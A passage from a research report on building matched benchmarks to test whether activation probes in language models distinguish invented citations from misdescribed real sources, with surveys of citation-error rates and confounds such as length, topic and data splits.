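A wholly invented work is the easiest to detect, because a familiarity signal can respond to both the title and the authors. An invented work by real authors should be harder, because a familiar author may make the work seem familiar, as the Karpathy case suggests. A test should report the two categories separately, since a detector could succeed mostly by responding to unfamiliar names.

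Chen and colleagues found that probes can also detect wrong bibliographic details to some extent, though perhaps partly from the surface form of the text.

A contradicted claim, or a true claim with the wrong source, can conflict with the model's knowledge only if the model has learned the relevant fact. Before including such an item, researchers can check for that knowledge by asking the model a plain question, such as which paper introduced BERT.

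Absent claims are a harder problem. Training text rarely mentions what a paper does not contain, so a model has few chances to learn that Vaswani and colleagues never asked readers which translations they preferred. A detector might respond to the lack of a learned link between the paper and the claim. But a true detail from the middle of the methods section may also lack a learned link, in which case the detector would flag both. The test therefore needs to compare absent claims with true statements that are equally obscure. Absent claims are probably also the most common serious error people make, so leaving them out would make the test easier but much less useful.

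A secondary reference involves no falsehood for an internal signal to detect, because the claim is true and appears in the cited source. The error is a breach of scholarly convention, and the rater decides whether it matters. Counting such items as misattributions would unfairly lower a detector's score.

Overstated claims are false, but often only by a matter of degree, and raters may disagree about where an acceptable summary ends. This disagreement limits the score that any detector can achieve. Suppose that a fifth of the statements labelled "overstated" are in fact acceptable, and that a perfect detector scores them like any other correct statement. Its AUROC would be

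$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$$

The labels for wholly invented works have far fewer mistakes, because anyone can look up a title. The same perfect detector would score close to 1.0 on those labels, so $\Delta$ would be about 0.1 even though the detector responds only to falsehood. The main comparison should therefore be between invented works and claims that are absent, contradicted or credited to the wrong source. Overstated claims should be reported separately, with the raters' level of agreement.

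## How often models invent sources and how often they misdescribe real ones

A detector's pooled score depends on the mix of errors in the test, so a realistic test has to include each kind of error in the proportion that models make it. Many studies count invented references, but few count false descriptions of real sources, so any estimate of the mix has to draw on research about human authors.

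Error rates also depend on when researchers check the references. Checking references that a model has just written measures how often the model makes errors. Published papers give a less direct measure, because authors, editors and reviewers have already removed some references, and most of the rest probably never came from a model.

### References written on request

Walters and Wilder (2023) ran one of the early studies, checking 636 references that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced on 42 topics. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references in that study and GPT-4 invented 18%. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.

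Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders. The model invented 35 of its 176 references. Of the 141 real ones, 45.4% had errors and 77 were fully correct, according to Tech.co's *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*. In total, 99 references (56%) were invented or had errors, although the study's abstract gives the share as "nearly two-thirds".

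Two medical studies tested newer models. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* examined 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* pooled 300 references on neurological intensive care from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4.

| Study | Model | Invented | Real but with errors | Invented, as a share of all faulty references |
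|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | 55% | 19% | 74% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | 18% | 20% | 48% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20% | 36% | 35% |
| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | ChatGPT-5 | 7% | 44% | 14% |
| *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations* | Three models pooled | 28% | 27% | 52% |

The errors in the fourth column are citation errors. None of these rates covers what a model said about a paper's findings.

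The rate at which models invent references has not fallen steadily since GPT-4, and about half of all references still contain some error. The studies differ in topic, prompts and grading, so the table can't show whether one model is better than another. The count of invented references for ChatGPT-5 depends a good deal on grading. The model got 840 titles wrong, but the graders classed only 195 references as invented, so they treated at least 645 references with wrong titles as citations of real papers.

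Models invent more references when the topic is obscure. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. The real papers that models cite tend to be well known. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes an analysis of 274,000 references from GPT-4o. About 90% of the real ones were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field. If models misdescribe these papers, the errors will mostly concern well-known entities, the hardest case for a familiarity signal.

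### How the matching rule changes the rate

The largest of these comparisons, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (March 2026), covers 69,557 references generated by ten models in four fields. The rate of "hallucinated" references was 42% overall and ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These rates depend heavily on the scoring. Each reference gets up to 60 points for resembling a real title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and any reference scoring below 80 counts as hallucinated. Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduces the range to 9.3–23.8% and the overall rate to 17%.

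Neither cut-off separates invented works from badly cited real ones. A citation with the correct title but the wrong authors and year scores 60 points, so it counts as hallucinated even though a reader could easily find the paper. One with the correct title and year but entirely wrong authors scores 80 and passes. An invented title can also score 60 if it shares a third of its words with the title of a real paper that has the same authors and year.

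The study classes 58% of the hallucinated references as probably real papers and 31% as corrupted versions of real titles. The remaining 11%, or 4.5% of all references, bear little or no resemblance to any indexed work. The invention rate could therefore be 4%, 17% or 42%, depending on which of these groups count as invented.

A check by GPT-4.1-mini with web search rules out the highest of these figures. It found that 71 of 75 references scoring between 65 and 79 were real, but only 8 of 75 scoring below 65. It doesn't show whether the correct figure is 4% or 17%, because the model searched for exact titles and authors and could have missed real works with corrupted titles.

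### Detecting invented references without activations

Asking several models the same question is a good way to check whether a paper exists. Titles named by only one of the ten models matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles named by two models and 95.6% for those named by three or more. Asking one model repeatedly also helps. References that appeared in only one of three runs matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two.

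Semantic entropy also relies on the tendency of invented answers to vary. However, agreement on a title does not show whether the paper is described accurately. Filtering by agreement also favours famous papers, because several models are more likely to name them.

In the same study, a classifier trained only on the text of the references reached an AUROC of 0.876. It used 27 features, including the number of authors, the length of the title and the presence of a colon, with no lookups or model activations. On references from a model absent from its training data, its AUROC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

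Author lists and years were the most useful features for distinguishing hallucinated references from verified ones. "Et al." appeared in 5% of the hallucinated references and 22% of the verified ones, and the hallucinated references had slightly more recent dates on average.

The figure of 0.876 may overstate how well the classifier detects invention, for two reasons. First, more than half of its "hallucinated" examples are probably real papers. The score that produced the labels depends partly on authors and years, so a real paper with a missing or garbled author list is more likely to be labeled "hallucinated", and the classifier can learn to detect the bad formatting. Second, the researchers ran each prompt three times and split the references at random between training and testing, so copies of the same reference could end up in both sets.

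Even so, the result is a baseline for probes. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* uses spelling and punctuation to reach an AUROC within the range Chen and colleagues got from activations, though on different references. A probe that reaches 0.88 on invented references may therefore have learned only what a reader could see in the text. The classifier would not help with the BERT sentence, because a correct reference looks the same whatever claim it is cited for.

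### Newer models with web search

Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a cardiology preprint by Shin, Lee and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 270 review articles with web search on. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of medical papers. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's.

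Only 0.6% of the problems were complete inventions. Even for Gemini, that would be about 0.2% of its references, far below the rates in the earlier studies.

The study classed another 77% as misattributions, meaning that the reference gave a valid PubMed identifier that led to a different article. Yesil Science wrongly presents these as real papers cited for claims they never made. This report calls them citation errors, and the sentences they support may still be true.

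A cited paper may not exist even if its identifier is valid. In Linardon and colleagues' study, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs belonged to unrelated articles. If some of the cardiology references were also invented but had the identifiers of real papers, the 0.6% figure would be too low.

Web search doesn't guarantee a low rate of invention. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* finds that models with web search still invent citations. According to a review of Shi's *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, the share of hallucinated references ranged from 2.9% to 36.8% among six AI systems that write whole medical papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since the cardiology study, so its rates may not apply to the newer ones.

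### Invented references in published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure sources. The researchers measured how often this happened before language models came into wide use, and attributed any later rise above that rate to invented references. This method estimates how many references are invented but does not identify which ones.

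By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.27% in the medical archive PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers. If those trends continued to December, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The estimate covers only references with non-existent titles, so it excludes real titles with invented authors.

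Topaz, Roguin and colleagues found a much lower rate in a second audit, "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers", published as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, spread over 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. The share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

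The latest rate was 56.9 invented references per 10,000 papers, according to *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (Lin, 2026), an interview with Topaz. The audit checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.014% of references were invented. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive several months earlier is nearly twenty times higher.

Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of which references to check. Topaz and colleagues left out the 23% that had no PubMed identifier (HealthDay, 2026). A paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so the excluded references may contain most of the inventions. The team also tested how many of the flagged references were really invented, but not how many inventions the system missed (Practical Neurology). Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if authors have begun to cite more sources that catalogues don't cover.

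Smaller audits show how easily automatic matching can exaggerate the problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology. Title matching flagged 2,950 papers, but manual checks confirmed a hallucinated reference in only 295. The share of papers with a confirmed hallucinated reference still rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. The first version of İlter's audit of survey papers reported that 17.0% of citations did not lead to any source. İlter later corrected the audit and warned that errors in reading PDF files can make real references look invented, for example when lost spaces break an identifier.

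Checks after submission remove few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% get past arXiv's moderators. When bioRxiv preprints containing invented references were later published in journals, 85.3% of those references remained.

### False descriptions of real sources

There is more evidence about invented sources than about misdescribed ones because checking a description requires reading the source, while checking that a source exists only requires looking it up. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in one study, while the 46 studies in the largest medical review of quotation accuracy checked 32,074 statements in total. Raters also agree more often about references than about quotations. In the study of neurological intensive care, two raters had a kappa of 0.91 for references, compared with an average of 0.73 for quotation errors.

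Zhao and colleagues nevertheless say, without giving a count, that false claims about real sources are more common than invented titles. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, also gave no count when he told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations are the "bigger and more important problem".

*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* counts invented studies and errors about real ones in the same text. Versions of GPT and Gemini drafted updates to a guideline on a rare lymphoma. GPT invented 12 studies and took the wrong data from a study 15 times. It reported 16 of 26 study results correctly, while Gemini reported 20 of 23 correctly. Both models also tended to overstate the evidence, for example by calling modest benefits "practice-changing".

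GPT got 38% of study results wrong, whereas human authors seriously misdescribe a source in about 8% of statements. But a numerical trial result is easier to get wrong than a general description, and 26 results about one disease are too few to generalise from.

### Estimating the mix

Let $r$ be the share of references that a model invents and $m$ the share of statements about real sources that are seriously wrong. If invented and real references support the same number of statements on average, the share of serious errors that are misattributions is

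$$f = \frac{(1-r)\,m}{r + (1-r)\,m}$$

The estimates below set $m$ at 8%, the human rate for major errors, because the counts from models are too small to give a reliable rate. The last column gives the pooled AUROC of a hypothetical detector that scores 1.0 on invented works and 0.5 on misattributions.

| Estimate | Invention rate $r$ | Basis for $r$ | Misattributions, as a share of serious errors | Pooled AUROC |
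|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28.3% | Three models pooled, neurological intensive care | 17% | 0.92 |
| Middle | 7.1% | ChatGPT-5, orthopaedic guidelines | 51% | 0.74 |
| High | 0.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash with web search, cardiology | 98% | 0.51 |

The same detector looks excellent with the low mix and useless with the high one.

The middle estimate is the most sensitive to the borrowed human rate. It falls to 34% if models seriously misdescribe 4% of real sources, and rises to 72% if they misdescribe 20%. Of the 27 errors in GPT's lymphoma drafts, 15 (56%) were misattributions. This agrees with the middle estimate, but may be a coincidence with numbers this small.

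The high estimate is more robust. A model that can look up its sources may misdescribe them less often than people do, but even at a rate of 1%, misattributions would make up about 85% of serious errors. Published papers are also close to the high estimate. At the human rate of 8%, misattributions would make up 97% of serious errors in PubMed Central and 80% on SSRN.

A test of a model writing from memory can reasonably start with equal numbers of invented sources and misattributions. For a model that searches the web, misattributions should get nearly all the weight. One test can work for both kinds of model if it includes enough of each error to score them separately, since anyone can then recalculate the pooled score for a different mix.

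## Building matched test items

Comparing the two kinds of error fairly requires statements that differ in the error and in as little else as possible. The five steps in building them are finding out what the model knows, writing the statements in sets, matching their surface features, checking them against the sources, and dividing them into training and test groups.

### Finding out what the model knows

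Building matched test items starts with a pool of real papers, some famous and some obscure. To test whether a model recognises a paper, researchers should ask for something the title doesn't reveal, such as the first author. A model can infer that "Tidal Gating for Low-Memory Translation" is about translation without recognising the paper.

They should then ask for the exact fact that the test statement will use, in about ten different wordings, because a single answer is a poor guide. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of wording in October 2026. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. They sorted the questions that a model first got wrong into three groups:

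- If any variant produced the right answer, the error was a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know that it was Noah's ark.
- If every variant produced a confident wrong answer, the error was a "confabulation".
- If no variant produced the right answer but at least one produced an admission of uncertainty, the error did not count as a hallucination.

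When the model was told only to answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% fell into the uncertain group. When it was also told it could say "I don't know", the share of semantic illusions barely changed (64%), but confabulations fell to 4% and the uncertain group grew to 32%. Ten paraphrases gave much the same labels as 30 (kappa of about 0.8).

Confabulations, the errors that persisted through rewording, were much harder to correct than semantic illusions. Seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and 4% of the confabulations. They missed 36% of semantic illusions and 34% of confabulations. Once the models could say "I don't know", the methods missed half of the remaining confabulations, though this varied widely by method. Methods that use internal activations detected confabulations better than semantic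 illusions, so a probe may have an advantage on persistent errors.

However, one right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. Llama answered the typical semantic illusion correctly in only 13% of the 30 paraphrases, and Gemma in 17%. A model that guesses correctly one time in twenty has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten tries ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) and a 79% chance in 30. When choosing test items, it is safer to count a fact as known only if at least nine out of ten answers are right. A model guessing between two equally likely answers would pass about 1% of the time.

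Reworded questions may also fail to identify facts on which a model's answers change easily under challenge. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to estimate how strongly a model supports a statement, both alone and when preceded by "Given" and another statement. They then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among statements with equal initial support, those whose support had depended more on the accompanying statement shifted more under challenge in 83% of model and subject combinations. Some of the ten questions are therefore worth asking after unrelated text.

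### Three causes of one misattribution

Suppose a model gives the wrong translation score for "Attention Is All You Need". The ten answers help to show why:

- The model may lack the fact, in which case its answers usually scatter over several figures.
- It may have learned a false version, in which case it gives the same wrong figure nearly every time.
- It may know the right figure, give it in nearly every direct answer, and still write the wrong one in a longer text.

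The last case can be common. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes questions about scientists in which a model must choose between two candidates. The researchers also asked separately about the fact that rules out one candidate and the fact that fits the other. One version of Claude answered both correctly for 76% of the questions, but still chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of all its errors, while complete ignorance could explain at most 5.5%.

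A single label for misattribution hides these differences, and a detector's score can depend heavily on them. A false statement can conflict with a model's knowledge only if the model has learned the fact. If it has learned the false version, the false statement fits and the true one conflicts, so a detector that works by finding conflict will rank them the wrong way round. Imagine a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 on known facts, 0.5 on missing ones and 0.1 on false beliefs. If these make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the misattributions, and all are compared with the same correct statements, the pooled AUROC is

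$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

This detector works well on the only items where the model knows enough to recognise the error, even though it looks mediocre overall. Researchers must therefore score each group separately and sort the items again for every model they test.

### Writing the statements in sets

The closest published precedent is Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). They used the same template for true, false and invented statements, such as "The city of Mâcon is in France" (true), "The city of Dharān is in Ecuador" (false) and "The city of Staakess is in Marbate" (invented). They tested 16 models and found that probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented ones as true or false. A statement about an invented entity is evidently not just an extreme case of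 a false statement, so a probe's training data needs examples of both kinds of error.

In the invented statements, both the city and the country are made up, which gives a detector two unfamiliar names. For test items about papers, it is better to change the source and keep the claim.

"Attention Is All You Need" offers a suitable claim. Vaswani and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. Their best scores were 28.4 for English-to-German and 41.8 for English-to-French. Swapping them produces a subtle error, since the paper, the tasks and both figures are real. The core of the set is three statements:

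- Correct: On English-to-German translation, the best BLEU score in "Attention Is All You Need" was 28.4.
- Misattribution: On English-to-German translation, the best BLEU score in "Attention Is All You Need" was 41.8.
- Invented source: On English-to-German translation, the best BLEU score in "Tidal Gating for Low-Memory Translation" was 28.4.

Each statement ends with the figure because a detector can't judge the claim before the figure appears.

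These three statements leave a loophole. A model may have learned that translation systems score lower on German than on French, so 41.8 could look wrong for German whatever the paper. Adding the French results and making the same swap in the invented paper closes it:

| Claim | In "Attention Is All You Need" | In "Tidal Gating for Low-Memory Translation" |
|---|---|---|
| 28.4 for English-to-German | Correct | Invented source |
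| 41.8 for English-to-French | Correct | Invented source |
| 41.8 for English-to-German | Misattribution | Invented source, swapped result |
| 28.4 for English-to-French | Misattribution | Invented source, swapped result |

In the middle column, each figure and each language appears once in a correct statement and once in a false one. A classifier that only adds up evidence from single words therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on misattributions. The swapped results in the last column are a control. If the swap raises a detector's score as much for the invented paper as for the real one, the detector is responding to an unusual result rather than to what the paper reported.

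The set counts as known only if the model gave both figures correctly in the first step. The set also needs a correct statement about a real but obscure translation paper, to show whether the detector mistakes unfamiliar papers for invented ones. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) adds the opposite control, using invented cities from novels, films and games, whose names a model may recognise. An equivalent for publications is the *Necronomicon*, a famous book that exists only in H. P. Lovecraft's stories.

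Invented names have to be checked too, because some turn out to be real. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated 500 city names from letter patterns in real ones. They eliminated 190 using a geographical database and another 91 using web searches, which left 219. Invented titles need a similar search for exact and near matches. Researchers should not discard an invented title because the model claims to recognise it, since that would leave only the easy cases and make the detector look better than it is.

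### Matching length, topic, format and plausibility

A detector can score well by using anything that differs systematically between correct and false statements, and length is a common example. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple measures of answer length often did as well as elaborate detectors, including semantic entropy. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of one model's answers that contained a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Uncertainty scores did not consistently depend on length in that study, but a trained probe could still learn to use it.

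Differences in topic and format can distort results just as much. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, re-examined a leading detector called ReDeEP on RAGTruth, a collection of answers from three tasks. One task asks the model to turn structured data into prose. For LLaMA-2 7B, 86% of the answers to that task contained hallucinations, compared with 52% and 46% for the other two. A rule that flagged every answer to the data task, without looking at the answer, had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for ReDeEP. Within the separate tasks, ReDeEP's AUROC was only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58. A probe on the same model's activations identified the data task perfectly from the format of its prompts, so any detector that uses activations could also score well by recognizing the task.

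The writer's style is another possible clue. *Lost in Speech* (2026) examines detectors trained on true articles by people and false ones by a language model. The researchers had a model rewrite 290 true articles without changing the facts. One detector flagged 35% of the originals and all of the rewrites. Another flagged 59% of the rewrites but 89% of the false machine-written articles, so it had learned something about truth as well as style. In a matched set, the same person or model should write all the versions.

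Plausibility is the hardest feature to match. A false claim that any specialist would reject tests general knowledge of the field rather than knowledge of the paper. Swapping details within one paper helps because each detail is realistic. When no swap is possible, researchers can show specialists the claims without naming the papers, ask them to rate how likely each claim is to appear in a paper on the topic, and keep pairs with similar ratings.

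### Clues built into benchmarks

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (*PARALLAX*, May 2026) looked for such clues on a larger scale. They tested 22 detection methods on six collections of questions and answers. In four of the collections, the prompt contained both the correct answer and a hallucinated one.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that compares the wording of the two answers to each question and uses no activations. On HaluEval, one of the four collections, the baseline's AUROC was 0.98, and their probe, DRIFT, reached 0.96. When Llama-3.3-70B answered the questions freely instead, DRIFT's AUROC dropped to 0.62.

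The drop is good evidence that the original score was misleading, but the missing clue may not explain all of it. ChatGPT wrote the errors in HaluEval, whereas those in the rerun were Llama's own and may have been harder to detect. The baseline also requires knowing which answer is the reference, so it can show that the wording differs but not that a particular detector uses the difference. On a collection of legal questions, for example, the baseline scored 0.89, while DRIFT scored only 0.53.

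Some probes did well even when the prompt didn't contain both answers. On HaluBench, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the answers as freely generated, DRIFT and an older probe, SAPLMA, both reached 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across twelve models. But the text baseline scored 0.77 there, so the probes' advantage over it was about 0.14. On RAGTruth, both probes were slightly below chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, although their results include a 0.39 and a 0.78.

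Researchers should show the model one statement at a time from a matched set, never the correct and false versions together. They should also train a classifier on the words of the statements alone and report its score beside the probe's.

### Checking every statement against the paper

Two raters should read the full paper, including its tables and appendices, and judge whether it supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each statement. They should do this without knowing the statement's intended label, and note any relevant passage. If they disagree with each other or with the intended label, the statement needs rewriting or removing.

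The Transformer example shows why checking only a paper's abstract isn't enough. The abstract and results table give a BLEU score of 41.8 for English-to-French, but a sentence in the results section gives 41.0. The swapped statements are false with either figure, but a test item that used 41.0 as the "wrong" figure would have a disputed label. The word "best" is also needed, because the paper reports a second English-to-German score, 27.3, for a smaller model.

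Raters can agree well on simple questions. In *The Illusion of Progress*, three people who judged 200 short answers agreed with a kappa of 0.80, somewhat higher than the average in medical studies of quotation accuracy. Raters should agree at least as well on statements written for a test, since the writers can avoid vague wording.

Automatic labels can change the result of a test. *The Illusion of Progress* compares labels from a language model with labels from ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. On one set of Mistral's answers, a detector that used token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE labels but 0.58 with the language model's labels, which agreed much better with people's judgments. Obeso and colleagues found that Claude made some labeling mistakes even with web search.

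### Keeping related statements together

All statements about one paper, real or invented, should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a probe can memorise titles, which distorts the two scores in opposite directions.

If the correct statement about a real paper is in the training group and the misattribution is in the test group, a probe that has learned to associate the title with correct statements will give the misattribution too low a score. With an invented paper, every statement is an error, so memorising the title helps the probe. Splitting a paper's statements between the two groups therefore lowers the AUROC for misattributions, raises it for invented sources and exaggerates $\Delta$. This could make a probe appear to detect only familiarity when it detects more than that.

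Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept all statements about the same city-country pair in one group, so a statement and its negation always stayed together. That rule is too weak for this purpose because "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is in Estonia" contain different pairs, so one could be in the training group and the other in the test group.

Closely related papers also belong in the same split, because a probe trained on statements about BERT could learn facts about wording and typical results that help with statements about the Transformer. A stricter test holds out a whole field. Detectors often fail such tests. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on another collection, the overall AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55.

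### The model's own errors and inserted errors

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) classifies benchmarks by where their errors come from. Natural errors occur while a model does an ordinary task. Semi-natural errors are also the model's own, but testers make them more likely, for example by withholding a text the model needs. Testers insert synthetic errors themselves, as with the swapped BLEU scores.

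Natural errors are the ones users encounter, but a tester can't control their number or kind. A model that invents 0.2% of its references would have to write about 50,000 references to produce 100 invented ones. Natural errors also rarely come with a matching correct statement.

Inserted errors solve these problems, but the activations then come from a model reading a statement rather than writing it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that this can make a large difference. They had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then gave each model its own answers and those of the others. Every model's next-token predictions had the lowest entropy on its own text. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

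G. and Lindsey also compared a model's activations on its own replies with its activations on another model's replies, in the same chat format. The direction that represented surprise in one case was nearly at right angles to the direction that represented it in the other, and the same was true of entropy. A probe that learned to use one of these directions from inserted statements might therefore not work while the model is writing.

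Models can also use earlier activations to tell whether they meant to write something. In an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When they also added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's activations before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.

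Other evidence suggests that the problem may be modest for some probes. Obeso and colleagues' probes usually did almost as well on text from another model. But that text still contained a model's natural errors, so the result doesn't show how probes respond to errors written by a tester.

Inserted errors can at least help train detectors that read finished text. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector trained on errors that a language model inserted into peer reviews. The detector found all 20 genuine errors in 1,161 real reviews, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate is per review, it raised about 250 false alarms. With only 20 errors, the result is compatible with a true recall as low as 83%.

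The best plan is to use both inserted and natural errors and score them separately. Inserted errors can provide the main comparison, because only they allow close matching. The questions from the first step provide natural errors with little extra work. When a model answers the same question correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others, researchers can pair a right answer with a wrong one. These pairs leave out stable false beliefs, which never produce a right answer. If $\Delta$ is similar for both kinds of error, whether the model read or wrote the error probably matters little for that detector.

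### Faults that spoil a set

Most faults leave a sign that a simple check can reveal:

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| False statements are longer or shorter than correct ones | Length alone gives an AUROC well away from 0.5 |
| One topic or format contains most of the errors | The score falls when researchers calculate it within each topic or format |
| A different writer produced the false statements | The detector flags accurate rewrites in that writer's style |
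| The false claims are implausible for any paper | Changing the claim raises the score just as much when the paper is invented |
| The prompt contains both the correct and false versions | The score falls when the model sees one statement at a time |
| The correct statements are all about famous papers | The detector flags true statements about obscure papers |
| An "invented" paper exists or closely resembles a real one | A title search finds an exact or near match |
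| The model never learned the facts in question | The score for misattributions is near 0.5 overall but higher for known facts |
| Some labels are wrong | The raters disagree, or the "correct" statements with the highest scores prove false on rereading |
| Statements about one paper are in both training and test groups | $\Delta$ shrinks when researchers split the statements by paper |

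## Running the comparison and calculating the result

Even with a matched set of statements, some of the researchers' choices can create or hide a difference between invented sources and misattributions. One such choice is where in each statement to read the activations.

### Where to read the activations

Take the statement "On English-to-German translation, the best BLEU score in 'Attention Is All You Need' was 28.4." Three positions are worth recording:

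- At the last token of the title, the model has processed the name of the source but not the figure. The activations can show whether the model recognises the paper, but not whether the statement is true.
- At the tokens of "28.4", the activations can reflect whether the figure fits the paper.
- At the full stop, they can reflect the whole sentence, mixed with whatever the model computes in preparation for the next one.

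The title position also tests the code. As explained earlier, the AUROC for misattributions there must be exactly 0.5 in a matched set, so any other value means there is an error in the matching or the scoring.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, measured how much the position matters. They let models answer questions freely and trained a separate probe for each position, choosing its layer on separate validation data. The "answer tokens" below are the words that make a reply right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in a reply about the capital of Connecticut. The figures are AUROCs for the chat versions of two models:

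| Model and questions | End of question | Answer tokens | Last token of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8B, trivia | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

On trivia, much of the signal is present before the answer begins, which is what we would expect if the probe mostly detected hard questions or unfamiliar subjects. Reading the answer tokens adds 0.06 to 0.09. Orgad and colleagues pooled all errors in this comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the extra signal comes from errors about familiar subjects.

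The end of a long reply is a poor place to read the model's internal signals. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) attributes this to noise from replies that drift off the subject or repeat themselves, and uses the last token of the first sentence instead. This problem should be small for the matched statements because they end with the figure. Orgad and colleagues found that the token just after the answer worked about as well as the answer's last token.

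A figure or name often takes several tokens, so the researchers need a rule for turning the tokens' scores into one score. Orgad and colleagues used the last token of the answer, while Obeso and colleagues used the highest score in the span. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) compares each position in a false span with correct tokens, on the hypothesis that some positions are easier to detect. Any of these rules can work if the researchers choose it before seeing the test results and apply it to both kinds of error. The highest-score rule also requires the true and false figures to have the same number of tokens, because a longer span has more chances to include a high score.

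A probe can read the right tokens without using the connection between the source and the claim. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, trained probes on answer tokens in 12 models and then blocked attention to the key words of the question. This changed the probe's output for some answers but hardly affected it for others. Removing the question entirely also had little effect on the second group, so the probe must have relied on the answer alone. The output depended on the question more often for popular subjects than for obscure ones. Blocking attention to random words of the question made little difference.

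Researchers can run the same experiment on matched statements by blocking attention to the title and scoring every statement again. If the AUROC for misattributions stays the same, the probe is responding to how plausible the figure is for any paper rather than whether it belongs to this one.

Picking the best layer after the test also inflates the result, as Brzezinka showed with shuffled labels. Researchers can avoid this by using only the training papers to choose the layer, or by fixing it in advance, as Li and colleagues did at 70% of the model's depth.

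### The training and testing grid

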